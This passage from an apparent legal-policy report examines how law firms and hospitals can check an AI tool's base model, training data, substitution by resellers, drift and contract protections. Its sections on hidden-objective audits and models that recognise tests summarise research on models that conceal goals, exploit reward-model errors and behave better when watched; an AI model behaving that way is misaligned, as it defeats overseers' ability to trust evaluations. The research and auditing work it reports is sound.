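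The public summary is more useful for tracing lineage. In its template, the Commission asks a developer to name any general-purpose model from which its own was made, and to identify models that generated synthetic training data. A lawyer could learn about both fine-tuning and distillation from a properly completed summary. But under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's model generally counts as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Fine-tuning on several thousand contracts takes far less, so Redmargin's vendor would not have to publish a summary.

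California's AB 2013 would apply to that vendor because it covers companies that substantially modify a model, and it counts fine-tuning as a substantial modification. The law took effect on January 1, 2026. xAI sued to overturn it, and in March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend it while the case continued. The vendor must post a summary of its datasets, including their sources or owners, whether they contain personal information or copyrighted material, and whether it used synthetic data. It does not have to name the base model or the model that generated the synthetic data. The California law therefore covers small vendors that the EU rules do not, but it requires less disclosure about lineage.

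### What vendors tell their customers

A lawyer can sometimes find a base model's name in a technical report when the marketing omits it. Thomson Reuters (2026) did not name the base of its Thomson model in the launch announcement, but referred readers to a technical report. In that report (*Thomson*), Chen, Parker and colleagues identify the larger version's base as Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B and acknowledge that they had no control over its training data.

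The report compares a base model with the models made from it, which few published reports do. One of these models is Snowdon, the intermediate version that was retrained to follow different values. The company ran the tests itself, and higher scores are better.

| Test | Qwen3.5 (base) | Snowdon | Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 85.3 | 97.3 |
| Robustness | 66.7 | 42.2 | 60.3 |
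| Safety under adversarial testing | 95.9 | 78.8 | 93.4 |

Snowdon was much more politically neutral than Qwen but did worse on the other two tests, and Thomson regained most of the ground lost on those two. A lawyer who looked up only Qwen's results would have badly underestimated Thomson's neutrality and slightly overestimated its robustness. A vendor's tests of the finished model are therefore more useful to a buyer than the base model's name.

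A lawyer who knows Thomson's lineage still can't tell from that which model read a particular contract. Thomson Reuters first used Thomson in one CoCounsel Legal feature, which reviews large sets of documents, and uses other companies' models elsewhere in the product. In August 2026 CoCounsel still relied mostly on Anthropic's Claude, according to The Next Web. The lawyer would have to ask which model each feature used, and ask again when the vendor changed the feature.

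Cursor did not disclose at launch that its Composer 2 model was built on Kimi. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that the company confirmed it after users pressed for an explanation. A Cursor executive said the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model. Many of Cursor's customers are programmers who know how to inspect software. A small law firm's vendor is less likely to face such scrutiny.

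### Comparing two models' answers

If the vendor will not name the base model, an outsider can look for a family resemblance. A black-box test uses only a model's answers, without access to its weights. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, describe one that works as follows:

1. The tester writes a large set of short, random prompts with no obvious continuation. "To be or not to" would be useless, because nearly every model continues it with "be".
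2. The tester sends the prompts to the suspect model, the suspected parent and several unrelated control models, and records the first word or word fragment of each answer.
3. The tester counts how often the suspect model agrees with the suspected parent, and how often it agrees with each control.
4. A statistical test checks whether agreement with the suspected parent is higher than agreement with every control by more than chance would explain. The more controls there are, the stricter the test.

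Suppose a firm runs this test on Redmargin's model with 500 prompts. The model agrees with its suspected parent on 250 (50%) and with the most similar control on 150 (30%). The usual test for comparing two estimated rates gives a standard error, a measure of how much a result varies by chance, of about 3.1 percentage points. The 20-point gap is therefore about 6.5 standard errors. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a billion tries.

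This rules out chance but does not prove that one model descends from the other, because two unrelated models trained on similar medical texts might agree unusually often. If the firm's only controls are general models, any other model trained on contracts could look like Redmargin's parent.

Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on hundreds of public models. In the table, precision is the share of identified parents that were correct, and recall is the share of real parent-child relationships the test found.

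| Prompts | Models with 1–4 billion parameters: precision / recall | Models under 1 billion: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% / 81% | 95% / 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% / 86% | 94% / 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% / 89% | 92% / 77% |

With 500 prompts, the test missed almost half of the real relationships among the smaller models. Adding prompts revealed more of them but lowered the test's precision, because it began to detect slight similarities unrelated to descent. The models were also tiny by commercial standards. Thomson's base model has about 397 billion parameters, roughly a hundred times as many as the largest model tested.

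The way a product formats its prompts can also make the test fail. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) measured several tests on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The method of Nikolić and colleagues scored 0.988 when every model received plain text, but only 0.556 when each model received prompts in its recommended format, as it would in a real product.

The Stemma test uses multiple-choice questions to check whether one model descends from another. It selects 40 questions that the suspected parent consistently gets wrong in the same unusual way, then checks whether the other model makes the same mistakes. Shared wrong answers are better evidence of lineage than shared right ones because unrelated models often agree on right answers. Across 770 pairs of models, Stemma found 87.8% of the related pairs and wrongly flagged 1% of the unrelated ones. It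 did at least as well when the models were given the instructions and document searches that real products use.

A 1% error rate is low for a test of one suspected parent but not for a search through many. If a firm tested 50 possible parents and the errors were independent, it would have about a 40% chance of at least one false match. Zhang and colleagues warn against using a Stemma score as the sole basis for an accusation. The test also needs detailed output from the suspected parent, which is easy to get for an open-weight model but not for most commercial ones, and it assumes the vendor is not trying to hide the relationship.

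A simpler obstacle for most lawyers and doctors is that their products don't let them ask such questions. Neither Redmargin nor Wardnote has a box for typing a multiple-choice question, and a vendor that added one for testing would probably also be willing to name its base model. These tests are more useful for checking a vendor's answer than for replacing it, for example when a hospital with technical staff negotiates access before signing a large contract.

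### Whether the advertised model is the one answering

Even if the vendor honestly names its model, the host may be running something else. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared answers from 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with answers from the weights Meta had released, and found detectable differences at 11 of them. Each check cost less than a dollar. A difference does not prove fraud, because a host may have compressed the model or set it up incorrectly, but some services' answers differed more from those of the released weights than a different model's would have.

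Unofficial resellers are a greater risk. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where they get that access. Of 24 model offerings from three resellers, 11 failed identity checks. Two offerings sold as GPT-5 behaved like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. The study excluded documented suppliers such as Microsoft's Azure, so it gives no reason to distrust a vendor that rents from one of them. But a clinic would have reason to worry if Wardnote's vendor had used an unofficial reseller to cut costs, and the vendor's paperwork might not mention the reseller.

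The study also shows why identity and performance need separate tests. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. Its score on a legal test also fell by more than 40 percentage points. Yet the identity check matched all three resellers' versions to Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a clinic that confirmed only the model's name would have missed the drop in accuracy.

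A test can also miss a substitution. One reseller's GPT-4o-mini appeared to be Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model. On a set of hard science questions, Qwen scored 42.93% and the real GPT-4o-mini 44.61%, so a buyer comparing those scores would hardly have noticed the swap. The gap was much wider on competition mathematics, where Qwen scored 3.33% and GPT-4o-mini 14.44%. Similarly, a clinic that tested Wardnote only on routine consultations might not detect a cheaper model that did worse on complicated cases.

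A host could also replace the model for only some requests, which is harder to detect. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tests for this by running its own copy of the advertised model and measuring how unlikely each of the host's answers is according to that copy's probabilities. It adjusts for settings that affect all the answers together, then counts the answers that still look out of place. When hosts swapped the model on one request in ten, the test detected them at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 comparisons, using 200 requests and less than $0.16 in API charges. Two older tests detected none of these swaps under comparable conditions. But *API-TAIL*'s results could depend on who supplied the substitute. Under ordinary user settings, it caught swaps to an earlier version of Qwen 69% of the time when the answers came from one provider, and never when they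 came from the developer's own platform.

A tester needs the model's weights to use this method, so it could work for a host running Redmargin's base model but not for the private model behind Wardnote. A test that needs only a model's answers can compare suppliers of the same private model, but it may be too sensitive. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes a test that asks models for random numbers, because different models tend to favor different numbers. The test flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model. The paper attributes the differences to numerical precision and low-level software, so a clinic that treated every flag as a swapped model would often accuse an honest supplier.

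### Detecting that a tool has changed

Gao and colleagues point out that a user can also compare a service's current answers with its earlier ones. A lawyer who still relies on a January test of Redmargin could save the contracts and results from that test, run the same contracts again each month and look for differences. The lawyer would need neither the model's name nor the vendor's cooperation.

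The lawyer would need more than one result per contract, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. In simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts with about ten answers each, and typically detected compression and other alterations 77.4% of the time. They also found that fine-tuning a model on computer code detectably changed how it continued Wikipedia articles. Retraining Redmargin on leases might therefore change its answers on supply contracts too.

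A less formal version would be enough for a small firm. It could run 20 old contracts three times in January to see how much the results normally vary, then run them again each month. If Redmargin flagged a missing liability cap every time in January but now flags it in only one of three runs, the firm should go back to reading contracts in full until it knows why. The comparison would not show whether the vendor had changed the model, the instructions or the document search, but in any of those cases the January test would no longer justify reading less.

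### Searching for a hidden objective

None of these methods shows whether a model has aims that it conceals. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, tested whether auditors could discover such an aim by giving a model one and asking four teams to find it. They taught the model to exploit errors in the software that scored its answers during training. For example, the model had been trained on documents saying that this software favoured recipes containing chocolate, so it added chocolate to recipes where it did not belong. It also learned not to admit what it was doing.

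The three teams that had the model's weights and training data all found its objective. They searched the data for suspicious documents, tried to provoke the model into revealing itself, and used tools that identify concepts active inside it. The fourth team could only question the model through an API and failed. Because only one team worked this way, the experiment cannot separate the effect of limited access from that of the team's skill or luck. But a law firm using Redmargin has even less access than the fourth team, because it cannot ask free-form questions.

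Researchers later automated the search. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic researchers reported that an AI agent investigating the same model found the objective in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when they combined the findings of many parallel investigations. *AuditBench* (2026) extended the approach to 56 models, each with one of 14 implanted behaviours that it did not disclose when asked. An automated investigator did best with tools that only questioned the model, which suggests that access to weights may matter less than the first experiment implied, although the investigator was free to ask the model anything.

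A failed search is weak evidence that there is nothing to find. If one model in a hundred has a hidden aim, and an audit that would detect it 42% of the time finds nothing, the chance that the audited model has one falls only from 1% to about 0.6%. These experiments also gave auditors an advantage, because the researchers had planted something and could check the answer. An auditor examining Wardnote's model would not know whether there was anything to find, or what it might look like.

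### Models that recognise a test

An audit may also mislead if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models could distinguish records of tests from records of ordinary use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

There is some evidence that recognising a test changes what a model does. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), Anthropic reported that the model remarked on being tested in about 13% of conversations with an automated auditor. When the researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising tests, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 not to take covert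 actions, and the rate in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also recognised tests more often, and the researchers found that this recognition reduced covert actions, so some of the improvement may disappear in ordinary use.

System cards are still worth reading, though good results deserve more doubt than bad ones, because a model that behaves badly in a test it recognises is likely to behave at least as badly elsewhere. A hospital may have an advantage over the developer because it can test Wardnote on recordings of real consultations, which should look less artificial than a staged scenario. But routine consultations give a model few opportunities to deceive anyone, so such a test would reveal little about hidden aims.

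### What each kind of buyer can find out

The table separates two parts of lineage, the base model and the training data, because one is much easier to discover than the other. It assumes the hospital has technical staff and enough business to bargain with vendors.

| | Solo practitioner | Large hospital | Specialist auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the data | Yes, from contracts and by asking | Yes, and it can make disclosure a condition of purchase | Yes, with access to contracts and systems |
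| Performance | Yes, for common tasks, by testing old files and repeating the test | Yes, including differences between groups of patients | Yes |
| Lineage: base model | If the vendor or developer discloses it | Usually, as a condition of purchase, with some ability to check | Often, with free access to the model and a suspected parent to compare |
| Lineage: training data | Public summaries only | The vendor's own fine-tuning data, if the contract requires it | Only with the developer's cooperation |
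| Alignment properties | The developer's published tests, if the model's name is known | The same, and the vendor's tests of the finished product | Partly, and a clean result proves little |

It would be practical to require solo practitioners to ask for the base model's name, read the system card and repeat a small test. This would take a few hours a year, and a vendor's refusal to answer would be useful to know. Requiring them to verify the vendor's answer would be impractical because the available tests need access that these products don't offer.

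It is reasonable to expect more of a hospital that runs an open-weight model itself. The hospital knows which weights it downloaded, can query the model freely and could hire an auditor to examine it, although the auditor would probably still lack the original training data. A clinic using Wardnote could not arrange such an audit itself, because only the developer can give an outsider access to the private model's weights and training records.

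## Surveys of what law firms and hospitals check before they buy

No known survey has counted how many lawyers or doctors ask a vendor for its base model's name or read the system card. The best national figures on checking come from hospitals, and they cover tests of accuracy and bias, not where a model came from. Surveys of lawyers mostly cover who uses AI and whether firms have a policy on it. Published checklists and contracts better show what buyers ask vendors, and most of them are about client data.

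### Hospitals that test models on their own patients

The American Hospital Association regularly surveys hospitals about their information technology. Nong et al. analysed the 2023 answers in *Health Affairs* in 2025, with a sample of 2,425 hospitals according to the University of Minnesota. Of the hospitals sampled, 65% used predictive models, which estimate things like a patient's risk of sepsis. Among those that used them, 79% had models from the company that supplied their health-record system, and some had developed their own. Of these hospitals, 61% had tested their models for accuracy on their own health system's data, and 44% had tested them for bias.

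A federal report, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), added the 2024 answers. The response rate was 58% in 2023 and 51% in 2024. Hospitals reported what share of their models had been "evaluated using data from your hospital or health system", choosing from all, most, some, few, none or "don't know".

| Among hospitals that used predictive models | 2023 | 2024 |
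|---|---|---|
| Tested all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Tested at least a few for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Tested all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Tested at least a few for bias | 73% | 74% |
| Monitored all or most models after introducing them | Not asked | 58% |
| Monitored at least a few | Not asked | 79% |

The 44% figure appears to count only hospitals that tested all or most of their models for bias. Another 29% had tested some or a few. Healthcare Dive's report that less than half of hospitals evaluate their models for bias seems to leave out this second group.

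In 2024, 15% of hospitals did not know whether anyone had tested their models for accuracy, and 21% did not know whether anyone had tested them for bias. By subtraction, only roughly 3% answered "none" for accuracy and 5% for bias. The chief information officer typically answered the survey. If that person doesn't know whether the hospital tested a tool for bias, the doctors using it probably don't know either.

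Belonging to a hospital group made more difference to testing than size did. In 2024, 76% of hospitals in a group had tested all or most of their models for accuracy, compared with 41% of independent hospitals. For bias, the figures were 62% and 31%. Hospitals with 400 or more beds were only somewhat ahead of those with fewer than 100, at 74% and 65% for accuracy. The gap between group and independent hospitals had widened since 2023, when the figures were 66% and 44%.

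The wording of the question may exaggerate that gap. A small hospital in a group could truthfully report a test that used data from a sister hospital 200 miles away, whose patients might be quite different. But money also matters, since Nong et al. found more local testing at hospitals with high operating margins and at those that had developed their own models.

Chang and colleagues also report that 66% of hospitals had a committee or task force specifically for predictive models, and 74% held more than one person or group accountable for evaluating them. The survey did not cover what the committees ask vendors. Its only question about the models' origin was who had developed them, and hospitals answered by category, such as "our EHR developer" (the company behind their electronic health records) or "a third-party developer". A hospital could answer correctly without being able to name the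 developer or any base model.

None of these figures covers Wardnote, because the survey was about models that classify patients or score their risk, and Wardnote writes text. No national figure is known for how many hospitals test note-writing tools on their own consultations. The share could well be lower than in the survey, because someone has to listen to the consultation to check a draft note, whereas a hospital can check a sepsis score against its records of who developed sepsis.

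### Lawyers' use of AI and their firms' policies

Lawyers have adopted AI much faster than their firms have written rules for it. 8am, which sells software to law firms, surveyed more than 1,300 legal professionals between September 19 and October 18, 2025, according to LawNext's *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year* (2026). Of those surveyed, 69% used general-purpose AI tools for work, up from 31% a year earlier. 8am's *2026 Legal Industry Report* (2026) reports that 42% of individuals but only 34% of firms used AI made for legal work, so some lawyers are probably using tools their firms have not adopted.

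In *AI Adoption Is Outpacing How Firms Manage It*, Heidrick (2026) reports for 8am that only 9% of firms had a written AI policy that they actively enforced, while 43% of respondents said their firm had no formal policy and no plans for one. A firm without a policy could still question its vendors carefully, but it is less likely to have given anyone that job. *The GenAI Governance Gap in Law Firms* (Simon, 2026) describes firms that have gone from banning generative AI to requiring it, while their lawyers still lack guidance on when it is risky.

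Large firms started using AI earlier than small ones. In the American Bar Association's 2024 technology survey, 30% of lawyers used AI, according to the ABA Journal. The rate was 46% in firms of 100 or more lawyers and 18% among solo practitioners. Those figures are now out of date. The State Bar of Texas' *Texas Attorneys' AI Use More Than Doubled Since 2024* (2026) reports that 62% of the state's lawyers use AI, up from 30% in 2024. The North Carolina Bar Association's *By The Numbers* (2026) cites a survey by the software company Clio that found very high adoption in solo and small firms. Bloomberg Law's *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows* (2026) reports that all 40 firms with at least 500 lawyers that described their technology to Bloomberg Law used AI tools made for lawyers.

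Small firms may therefore have nearly caught up with larger firms in using AI, but nobody seems to have measured whether they vet it as thoroughly. The published results of these surveys don't show how many lawyers asked a vendor about its base model.

The Texas results suggest one reason lawyers might not think to ask who developed the model they use. Among lawyers who used AI, 63% used ChatGPT, and its users generally know that OpenAI developed the model. The question matters more for specialist products such as CoCounsel, which 30% used and which has run on models from more than one company.

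### What the checklists and model contracts cover

Cleary Gottlieb's *Managing AI Risk* observes that many organisations vet AI suppliers under their traditional vendor policies, although AI tools carry risks those policies were not written to address. Published documents for lawyers take a similar approach. The *GAI Terms of Use Checklist* from the ARDC, the Illinois body that registers and disciplines lawyers, has eleven items on contract terms for generative AI. Ten concern data, such as who may train on it, where it is stored and when the provider deletes it. The other calls for the provider to follow recognised frameworks for security and AI risk.

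The Illinois ARDC goes a little further in the guide that accompanies the checklist. It tells lawyers to identify every subprocessor (any company that handles the data on the provider's behalf) and to request documents on how the provider manages AI risks. It also advises them to get written assurances that cover the underlying model's provider as well as the application. With a tool built like Wardnote, a lawyer who took these steps would learn which company supplies the model. With Redmargin, the lawyer might learn only who hosts it in the cloud, since the base model's developer never receives a client's contract.

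Texas Bar Practice's *Law Firm AI Vendor Addendum* (2025) is a short, ready-made document that a firm attaches to its agreement with a vendor. It requires the vendor to have documented procedures to test for harmful bias, evaluate accuracy and resist attempts to manipulate the system, and to explain the system's known limitations "where feasible". The firm can request documents or audit access, on reasonable notice, to verify this. The addendum has no clause on the base model or on notice of changes, so Redmargin's vendor could change models after signing without notice and still comply, provided it kept up its testing.

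*Customer Contracting Toolkit for B2B AI Services* (Bridge, Costales and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding of these documents. A trade association of patent and trademark owners published it, and it contains template contract terms for in-house lawyers at companies buying AI. One clause requires the vendor to identify any base model before the contract starts, or promptly whenever the customer asks in writing.

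The clause is about licensing, though. The vendor must name the model, summarise the licence's main restrictions, and warrant that it has the right to use the model. The drafters worried that a customer might lose a product because its vendor had breached someone else's licence. The same toolkit acknowledges that customers have "no visibility into or control over" the composition of the training data beyond what this clause discloses, and the clause does not mention training data. A law firm could still use the model's name for other purposes, such as looking up its system card.

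| Document | Data security | Base model | Original training data | Safety testing | Notice of model changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois ARDC checklist | Yes | No | No | Partly: recognised risk frameworks | No |
| Texas Bar Practice addendum | Yes | No | No | Partly: bias, accuracy, resistance to manipulation | No |
| Bridge and colleagues' toolkit | Yes | Yes: name and licence | Partly: copyright and similar claims | Partly: agreed service levels for safety | Yes: if the change could make the service worse |
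| CHAI model card for health AI | Partly: security practices | Yes | Yes: development data | Partly: known risks and biases | Partly: maintenance plans |

Some general advice to buyers covers training data. JD Supra's *Trick or Treat Contracts* recommends verifying that a vendor obtained its data lawfully and assessing whether the data represents the buyer's use. Other advice focuses on contracts and confidentiality. Wisconsin Lawyer's *Closed Source, Open Liability* (November 2026) recommends carefully evaluating vendor contracts, data organisation and internal safeguards, because even sophisticated systems can give unreliable results or expose confidential information.

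None of the documents in the table requires a vendor to share tests for deception or hidden aims. A hospital or law firm that wants to see those tests has to write its own question about them.

### Model changes, audits and liability

Vendors' documents vary widely in how precisely they identify models. DataRobot's *AI Policy* lists underlying models by name and links to their developers' training-data summaries and safety documents. The software company Conduct AI identifies its AI providers "at the company level" and states that individual models and versions do not count as separate providers. A customer with an approved list of these providers knows whose models the product uses, but the list would not change if Conduct AI switched between models from the same provider.

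Walter (2026), in *Your AI Contract Is Probably Not Addressing One Important Question*, argues that buyers negotiate hard over who owns the output but neglect what happens when the provider replaces the model. He advises them to settle how much notice they get, whether they can keep the old version for a while, and whether they can leave. Bridge and colleagues put similar protections into contract language. If a change is likely to make the service materially worse, the vendor must give written notice, and the customer can stay on the earlier version or end that part of the contract. The customer can also "pin" a version, keeping it unchanged for at least 12 months after its release.

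Redmargin's vendor could honour a pinning clause fairly easily, because it runs its own copy of the model and only has to keep the old file and pay for the servers. Wardnote's vendor can keep a version only as long as the model's developer keeps offering it. OpenAI gave three months' notice before retiring the model in Facchini's test, so a vendor in Wardnote's position could not guarantee 12 months.

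Audit rights are harder to get, and Bridge and colleagues expect vendors to offer summary reports instead. Their own template also forbids the customer to try to derive the model's training data or underlying architecture by any means, including automated querying. Lineage tests that compare two models' answers use such querying, so a vendor could argue that they break the contract. A hospital with the staff to run these tests should ask for a written exception.

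Standard terms put most of the risk of errors on the customer. Bristows' *The Roadmap episode 29* (2025), a law firm's review of AI providers' terms, quotes one provider that makes users "solely responsible" for evaluating the output, with human review as appropriate. In the same review, eight of ten providers could use customers' inputs to improve their services. *AI Vendor Liability Squeeze* (Loring and Sevener, 2025) reports that vendors' contracts are shifting liability to customers more aggressively, even as federal courts grow more willing to hold vendors accountable for discrimination. Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability* (2026) covers vendors that use AI to produce work such as reports or analyses, where the parties must decide who pays if the work is wrong.

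Suppose Redmargin's contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees of $6,000, and a law firm's client loses $400,000 over a missed clause. Unless a court set the limit aside, the firm could recover at most 1.5% of the loss from the vendor, even if the vendor had concealed a change of model that the contract required it to disclose. A promise to disclose such changes is therefore worth more if the contract exempts breaches of that promise from the limit.

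### Clients and insurers

Clients can require more of a law firm than any bar association does. Large companies usually give their outside lawyers written guidelines but seldom publish them, so it is hard to know how many of these guidelines mention AI models. Bloomberg Law's *The AI Black Box in Legal Subcontracting* (2025) describes clients as worried about their control over data, which weakens each time a firm passes documents to another vendor.

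Such a term can be strict. *The DTA's model AI clauses*, by the law firm Mallesons, discusses contract terms for Australian government agencies that require a supplier to get the agency's written approval before using an AI system to provide its services. Mallesons notes that this would cover a consultant who uses AI for background research. A bank that imposed the same rule on its lawyers could refuse to approve Redmargin until it knew the base model. But the rule would not require the bank to ask about the base model, and a client that cares mainly about confidentiality may approve the tool once it has seen the privacy terms.

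Malpractice insurers could also push firms to ask vendors about base models. A question on the application form would probably be enough, because an applicant who answers falsely risks losing cover. No form is known to include one. The little evidence available is about what policies cover rather than how firms vet tools. Legal AI Governance (2026), an anonymous website that tracks state rules, found no AI exclusions specific to Wisconsin but relays warnings that policies may not explicitly cover claims involving AI. A firm would be wise to confirm its cover with its insurer before it relies on a tool to read contracts.

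### Questions for Redmargin's vendor

A small firm could ask seven questions to cover what these documents leave out. Each is worth asking only if some answer would change what the firm does.

| Question | What the answer would change |
|---|---|
| Which base model and version does each feature use? | With the name, the firm can look up the system card and any published warnings. If the vendor refuses, the firm has less reason to rely on the tool and more reason to keep reading contracts in full. |
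| What did you fine-tune it on, and did another AI model write any of it? | If the vendor used only supply contracts, the firm tests leases separately. If an AI model wrote examples, the firm asks which one, because hidden traits pass most easily between copies of the same model. |
| What tests for honesty and safety did you run after fine-tuning? | If there were none, the developer's results may no longer apply, and the firm should not let the tool send email or edit files by itself. |
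| How often does it miss a risky clause, and in what kinds of contract? | The firm concentrates its own test on the weak spots and keeps reading those contracts in full. |
| Will you tell us before you change the model, the instructions or the document search? | With notice, the firm repeats its test before the change. Without it, the firm repeats the test every month. |
| Who receives our clients' contracts, and may anyone train on them? | The firm may need the client's informed consent, or a different product. |
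| What will you pay if the tool misses a clause or one of these answers is false? | If the answer is "almost nothing", the firm checks its own insurance before it cuts back on reading. |

For most small firms, the question about changes is the most useful, because the answer determines how long a successful test remains good evidence. A small firm can do little to verify any of the answers, so it should write them into the contract, which gives the vendor more reason to check them before signing.

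### What the surveys show about customary care

Courts often judge professionals partly by what their peers ordinarily do. These surveys are limited evidence of that because they record what people reported about their own institutions, and nobody checked the answers. A hospital that spent an afternoon comparing 50 predictions with patients' records and one that ran a year-long study could both report that they had tested a model for accuracy.

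Hospitals that test their models may also have been more willing to respond. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers by hospital size, ownership and region, but this doesn't account for differences in diligence. If 57% of the hospitals that responded in 2024 said they tested all or most of their models for bias, but only 40% of the others would have said so, the figure for all hospitals would be about 49%. This assumes a 51% response rate and similar use of AI in both groups.

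The surveys of lawyers have a different weakness: they count different things. 8am found that 54% of firms had provided no training on AI, while Law360's *The 2026 AI Survey* (2026) found that a majority of its respondents had received some. Both could be true, because large firms are few but employ many lawyers. An expert witness could therefore testify that training is customary or that it isn't, depending on which survey they cited.

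Even so, the hospital figures could matter in court. Suppose a patient sues a hospital in a large group that never tested its sepsis model. The patient could show that about three quarters of hospitals in large groups report testing all or most of their models for accuracy. An independent hospital facing the same claim could reply that most independent hospitals do not report doing so. If the law compares a provider with similar providers, the independent hospital could have a weaker duty to test, which would leave its patients less protected.

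The evidence that professionals customarily ask about lineage is much weaker. No survey shows that they commonly do, and the bar documents from Illinois and Texas leave out the base model's name. The Illinois ARDC also states that it does not intend its materials to establish practice standards. The best evidence for a client would be Bridge and colleagues' toolkit, which at least shows that experienced company lawyers consider the base model's name worth demanding. But they wrote it as an opening position for negotiation, mainly to address licences, and for companies with more bargaining power than a two-partner firm.

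Custom could change quickly. In late 2024, before AI use in 8am's survey doubled, WisBlawg (2024) quoted Matthew Beier, an executive at a Wisconsin malpractice insurer, who predicted that lawyers' duty of care would probably require them to use generative AI. If a profession can go from avoiding these tools to being expected to use them within a few years, it could come to expect its members to ask about a tool's base model just as quickly. This would be more likely if the question appeared on forms that firms already fill in, such as bar checklists and insurance applications.

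## Whether professional duties could serve as decentralized oversight of AI

If bar associations and medical boards required professionals to ask about a tool's base model and safety tests, the rule could affect many people besides their own clients and patients. Vendors would need answers, so developers who wanted to sell to them would have a reason to test models and publish the results. The rule's success would depend less on how many professionals asked than on whether they checked independently and shared their findings with one another.

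### How a lawyer's question could change a model

Suppose a state required lawyers to ask which base model a product uses and how the vendor tested the finished version for honesty. A small firm asks Redmargin's vendor, which has run no such tests and must now run them or lose the sale. If the results are bad, the vendor retrains the model, complains to the model's developer or switches to another model. Later, a firm that finds that Redmargin missed a clause reports the failure to someone who can warn the other customers and press for a fix.

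Regulators in several industries already use private contracts for oversight. *The New Gatekeepers*, a law article on private firms as public enforcers, describes rules under which a firm must reserve the right to inspect the companies it deals with, and must pressure or punish those that break the law. HIPAA uses a milder version, in which a clinic's contract obliges Wardnote's vendor to bind the model's developer, even if HHS doesn't know about either company. Such schemes save an agency money, but *The New Gatekeepers* warns that badly designed ones can give firms unaccountable power. If a large hospital group misread a system card and dropped a vendor, for example, the vendor would have no one to appeal to.

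Buyers currently exert little of this pressure. Bloomberg Law's *AI's Risks Fly Under Contract Drafters' Radar* (2026) reports that terms specific to AI were rare in a search of more than 670 publicly filed technology agreements signed since the start of 2023. Law firms and clinics seldom have to file their contracts publicly, so theirs may differ. The reporting step is also missing for lawyers, since no bar association is known to collect reports of faults in AI tools.

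### Kraakman's conditions for a good gatekeeper

The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman worked out when the law should make people responsible for misconduct they did not commit but could have stopped. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, was thinking of cases such as accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, sets out his four conditions for imposing such a duty:

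1. The misconduct is serious, and workable penalties on the wrongdoer do not deter it.
2. Private parties have too little incentive of their own to prevent it.
3. The gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever alternatives the market offers.
4. Legal rules can induce the gatekeepers to detect it at reasonable cost.

Misconduct causes only some of the problems a model can have. A vendor commits misconduct if it lies about its tests or secretly swaps in a cheaper model after promising not to. But if a developer trained a model in good faith on text that an attacker had planted, there would be little for a penalty to deter. Professionals might still keep the model out of use, but the theory gives less reason to make them liable for failing to.

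Penalties on vendors look weak. Standard contracts cap what a vendor pays, and Texas settled with Pieces Technologies over its accuracy claims without a penalty. A foreign developer that gives away its weights is even harder to penalize. But a large American developer has assets and a reputation to lose, and a state attorney general can sue it directly. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) argues that gatekeeper liability is justified only if adding it to direct liability deters wrongdoing at lower cost than the alternatives, and that this is very hard to show, at least to policymakers wary of new liability.

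Professionals already have some incentive to avoid bad tools, since invented citations can quickly bring sanctions. But a missed liability cap in a contract may take years to surface, and the client bears the loss first while the firm keeps the time it saved. Malpractice insurers add some pressure. *AI policy your bar association wrote is for BigLaw* (Walter, 2026) reports that insurers ask about AI use on renewal forms and sometimes require a written policy as a condition of coverage. A new duty would therefore add the most where a defect is hard to trace.

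Lawyers and doctors fit the condition about reliable prevention least well. A listed company needs an auditor's report on its annual accounts, and a pharmacist needs a prescription before dispensing many drugs, but nobody needs a lawyer's or doctor's approval to release a language model. Redmargin's vendor sells only to law firms and would have to respond if most of them asked the same question. Wardnote's developer rents its model to businesses of every kind and could lose all its clinic customers without losing much revenue. The developer of Redmargin's base model earns nothing from Redmargin, so law firms' refusal to buy Redmargin would hardly affect that developer.

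A rule binding every lawyer in a state would achieve more than the caution of a few, because a vendor that lost a careful firm could not simply sell to a careless one. The rule would mainly improve what vendors control, such as fine-tuning, testing and notice of changes, and would have much less effect on how the underlying models are trained.

The cost depends on what the duty includes. Asking takes an email, but checking the answer can be expensive. In Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* (2026), the health law professor Glenn Cohen says people in major hospital systems have told him that properly vetting a complex new algorithm can cost $300,000 to $500,000. Kraakman also took into account harm to innocent third parties. Patients would suffer such harm if a rural hospital gave up a useful stroke alert because it could not afford to vet it.

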